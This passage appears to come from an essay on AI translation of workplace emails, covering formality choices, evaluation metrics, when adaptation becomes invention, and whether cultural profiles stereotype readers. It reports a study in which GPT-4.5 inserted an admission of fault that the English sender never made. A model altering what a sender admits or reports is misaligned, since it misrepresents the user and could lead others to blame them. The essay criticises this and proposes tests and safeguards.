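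| Sehr geehrte Frau Weber, könnten Sie mir bitte bis Freitag den Bericht zusenden? Mit freundlichen Grüßen, Sam Miller | No | Yes |

Functional equivalence does not determine whether to use *du* or *Sie*, because Sam's email is meant both to get the report and to signal equality. *Du* keeps the signal but may seem presumptuous, while *Sie* avoids offence but loses the signal. Under skopos theory, the choice depends on what Sam wants most. *Sie* is safer if he just needs the report, but if he is introducing a first-name policy across the company, *du* is part of the message. A model can't infer his priority from the English, since many Americans write "Hey" without meaning anything by it.

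The choice of standard can also reverse the result of a test. Suppose a set of English emails averages 0.3 for formality, emails that Germans write in the same situations average 0.7, and a system's translations average 0.5. Even if the scale means the same in both languages, the translations are 0.2 too formal if they should match the English emails and 0.2 too casual if they should match the German ones. The style alignment score compares translations with their sources, whereas adaptedness and the Japanese readers' ratings measure how well a translation suits its audience. A system could therefore improve on one kind of measure and get worse on the other, even when both are scored correctly.

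### An apology the sender never made

In the Japanese study, adaptation went beyond style when GPT-4.5 added 私の確認不足 ("my failure to check properly") to the request in which an employee blamed a dashboard for the delay. In the English, the employee says that the dashboard's owner has promised an update within 24 hours. The employee also apologises for any inconvenience and promises to understand the update schedule better.

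Tenzer and colleagues treat this as successful softening, because mentioning one's own shortcomings makes it easier for the supervisor to accept the request. The detailed prompt had also asked for humility. The source text partly supports the phrase, since someone who promises to understand the schedule better presumably did not know it well. Admitting a failure to check is also so common in Japanese business apologies that a supervisor might read it as routine modesty.

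However, in the English original, the employee never admits to failing to check anything. A supervisor who took the phrase literally would think the employee had caused the delay, might remember it at the next performance review, and might see no need to fix the dashboard. The employee couldn't correct this impression without knowing about it. These consequences are hypothetical, but the readers' ratings can't rule them out, because nobody could tell without the English that the model had invented the admission.

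A tester could give some Japanese managers the email with the phrase and others the email without it, then ask who caused the delay. If both groups gave the same answers, the phrase would be a harmless formula. If the managers who read the phrase blamed the employee more often, the translation would have changed the facts the email conveys.

The translation could have been humble without admitting fault. The source already apologises for the inconvenience, so a translator could move that apology forward and strengthen it: ご迷惑をおかけし、誠に申し訳ございません (*go-meiwaku o okake shi, makoto ni mōshiwake gozaimasen*), "I am truly sorry for the trouble this causes." This wording suits a message to a supervisor and still blames the dashboard.

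### Where adaptation becomes invention

A workable rule is that a translation may change how the sender treats the reader, but not what the sender admits, promises, refuses or reports. It can add a stock opening that thanks the reader for continued support, because no reader would ask "What support?" It should not add an admission of fault, because the reader could ask about it and act on the answer.

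The rule allows some changes of content. languagehat (2025), in *More on AI Translation*, quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on a television notice that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies". A colleague from Mexico City found the literal Spanish bizarre, because the rubber duck is an icon of American culture. Livingstone recalls that they wrote *juguetes* ("toys") instead, which changed the image but made no new claim about pollution. When she tried the phrase in ChatGPT years later, it kept the ducks.

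Refusals are harder to judge because whether a softer wording is acceptable depends on how its readers understand it. If a translator turns "I can't attend" into the Japanese for "attending would be difficult", most Japanese readers will understand a refusal, but if a reader takes it as a maybe, the translation has changed the sender's answer. A tester can check this by asking readers a question such as "Will this person attend?"

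Senders don't need to hear about every change, and if a tool reported them all, people would soon learn to ignore its warnings. It could interrupt senders only for changes they might later be held responsible for.

| Change | Example | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Form of address | *Sie* for "you" | State the choice and offer the alternative |
| Stock phrase | Thanks for continued support | Explain it on request |
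| Strength | "Sorry" becomes "truly sorry" | Add a short note |
| Facts, blame or promises | "My failure to check properly" | Ask the sender before adding it |

A back-translation would help with the last row, because the admission would show up in English. The form of address needs a separate note.

### Do cultural profiles stereotype people?

Tenzer and colleagues suggest that translation tools should offer cultural profiles. A sender could choose "Japanese workplace" for honorifics and indirect wording, or "U.S. workplace" for clarity and directness. Profiles would save people from writing long prompts, but they would treat every Japanese manager alike.

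Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, explain how a collection of cultural facts can become a collection of stereotypes. Many researchers build such collections by searching online text for statements of the form "in this group, people accept this belief". Zhou and colleagues argue that this method mainly captures what people say about a group, which may differ from what its members do. For example, other Americans know that Midwesterners call a fizzy drink "pop", and may go on believing it after Midwesterners stop. The method also misses norms that nobody thinks to mention.

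Their argument is about collections of cultural facts, but it also applies well to the detailed prompt in the Japanese study, which told the model that Japan is "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist". With that profile, a Japanese manager who likes short, plain emails would receive emails with the same added humility as everyone else. The profile could also misrepresent the sender, since "U.S. workplace" could make a naturally tentative American sound blunt.

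Without the profile, though, the tool still imposes a norm through the model's default. Zhou and colleagues themselves say a system should not produce the same output for every culture, and designers should make such choices openly. They point out that a website offering "Spanish" rarely lets visitors choose a regional variety, so its designers have already decided which variety to support.

This reply shows that somebody has to choose a norm, but not that the choice should depend on nationality. Zhou and colleagues recommend designing for a particular use and audience. In a health care chatbot, for instance, how much patients know about medicine may matter more than where they come from. For an email, the relationship, the company's habits and the reader's messages are more specific than the reader's country. If Anna Weber signed her last email "Anna" and used *du*, that is better evidence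 of what she expects than any profile of German workplaces. Agarwal and colleagues similarly propose that the tool ask for samples of the sender's writing.

A tool may not need a description of the national culture, at least for languages like French, where Merx and colleagues got good results by describing only the situation. A sender can write "The reader is my supervisor" without generalizing about French people. But the model still has to infer what a French supervisor expects, and it may have learned that from national stereotypes. The sender should therefore be able to override the result, and a form of address that the reader has already used should take priority over the model's guess.
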